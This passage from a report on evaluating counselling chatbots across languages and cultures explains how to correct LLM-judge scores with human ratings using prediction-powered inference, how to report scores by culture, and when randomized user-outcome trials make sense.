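By the judge's scores alone, the model is only 0.10 points worse in Korean, but after correction the gap is 0.60. The team has to correct each language separately, because pooling the samples and applying the average correction of −0.65 to both languages would give scores of 3.65 and 3.55, leaving the gap at 0.10.

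The uncertainty comes from both sets of replies:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's scores / 1,000 + variance of the panel–judge differences / 100)

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the differences between the panel's and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.073 and a 95% interval of ±0.14. The panel's 100 ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 0.9, would give an interval of ±0.18. The panel would have to rate about 154 replies to match the corrected estimate's precision without the judge.

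Adding a poor judge's scores can make the estimate less precise than using human ratings alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced a version of the method that multiplies the judge's scores by a weight estimated from the data. The weight is close to zero if those scores hardly track the human ones, which limits the harm but also means the judge barely reduces the number of human ratings needed. If the *SPLIT* jury's correlation of 0.198 with the annotator on empathy also held within each language, 100 human ratings combined with the jury's scores would give about the same precision as 104 human ratings alone.

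Separate corrections can also make an overall average more precise when the judge's errors vary between parts of the data. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) tested this on summaries in several languages, and 300 human ratings gave the precision of about 600. The study grouped the summaries by the judge's score, so a counselling benchmark that groups responses by language may not save as many ratings. The method also assigns more human ratings to groups where the judge's errors vary more. If the differences between the panel's and the judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 in English and 0.9 in Korean, it would split 200 human ratings into 80 for English and 120 for Korean.

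The sample has to be random, not limited to replies that the judge liked. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people rate next. A team that adds ratings wherever the judge has done badly so far needs a newer variant.

Crisis replies need their own sample, because a correction based mostly on replies about loneliness and exam stress might not suit them. In the Bangladeshi study, the ICC between the judge and the psychologists was 0.71 overall but 0.57 for cases of self-destructive thoughts. The crisis sample can't be tiny, because the method's guarantees hold only for large samples.

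Even a perfect correction only reproduces the ratings each panel would have given, including the effect of its strictness. In the example, judging by the anchors, the Korean panel was 0.4 points stricter, and adjusting for this reduces the gap from 0.60 to 0.20. If the panels' differences on individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval around that 0.20 is ±0.25, so the Korean replies could be almost half a point worse than the English ones or no worse. More anchors and more human ratings would narrow the interval. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of panel members, and other counsellors might have produced a different gap.

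### Reporting a ranking or a profile

Developers should report core and local scores separately for each culture, with uncertainty intervals, because only the core scores can be compared between cultures. They should also report the raters' languages and expertise, as *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends.

A larger core of shared criteria allows more comparisons, but it is hard to maintain as developers add cultures. If each of ten cultures rejected a different two of 40 criteria, only 20 would remain, and those might be the least interesting ones, such as clarity and crisis referral. Scores would then be comparable across cultures but would cover little about family or religion. A team could keep more of the rubric by comparing two or three cultures at a time.

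A single ranking can hide important weaknesses. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten leading models at noticing cultural mistakes, at 76%, yet it gave unsafe answers to 43% of attacks. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave unsafe answers to only 8%, but 63% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. A counselling model that barely understands Hindi could likewise look safe because its answers are often irrelevant or incoherent.

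Separate scores for safety, understanding and cultural fit show when a model does well on one and poorly on another. A clinic can then exclude models that fall below a minimum safety score and rank the rest by what its clients need. Benchmark developers can also publish an overall ranking, as long as they state how much weight each score gets and treat models as tied when the data don't show a clear difference between them.

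### Expert ratings or user outcomes as the final check

Experts can judge a reply in minutes and recognise dangers that users miss, but their ratings don't show whether anyone felt better a month later. The most direct test is to assign users at random to two chatbots and compare their distress after several weeks. A trial needs nearly 800 people per language, not counting those who drop out, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Developers may have replaced both chatbots by the time the trial ends.

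Such a trial makes more sense for testing the benchmark than for testing every new model. A team could choose two chatbots with clearly different Korean scores and find out whether the higher-scoring one helps Korean users more. Because both groups of users answer the same Korean questionnaire, the comparison doesn't depend on whether the questionnaire's scores mean the same in English. Comparing the size of the benefit between Korea and the US would depend on that, so it would require the invariance tests that psychologists use.

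User outcomes can't replace expert judgment on safety, because a study of 800 people may include very few who reach a crisis. For ordinary support, outcomes should count more than ratings. If a trial shows that the higher-scoring chatbot helps Korean users less, the team should revise the Korean criteria, even if every counsellor on the panel approved them.
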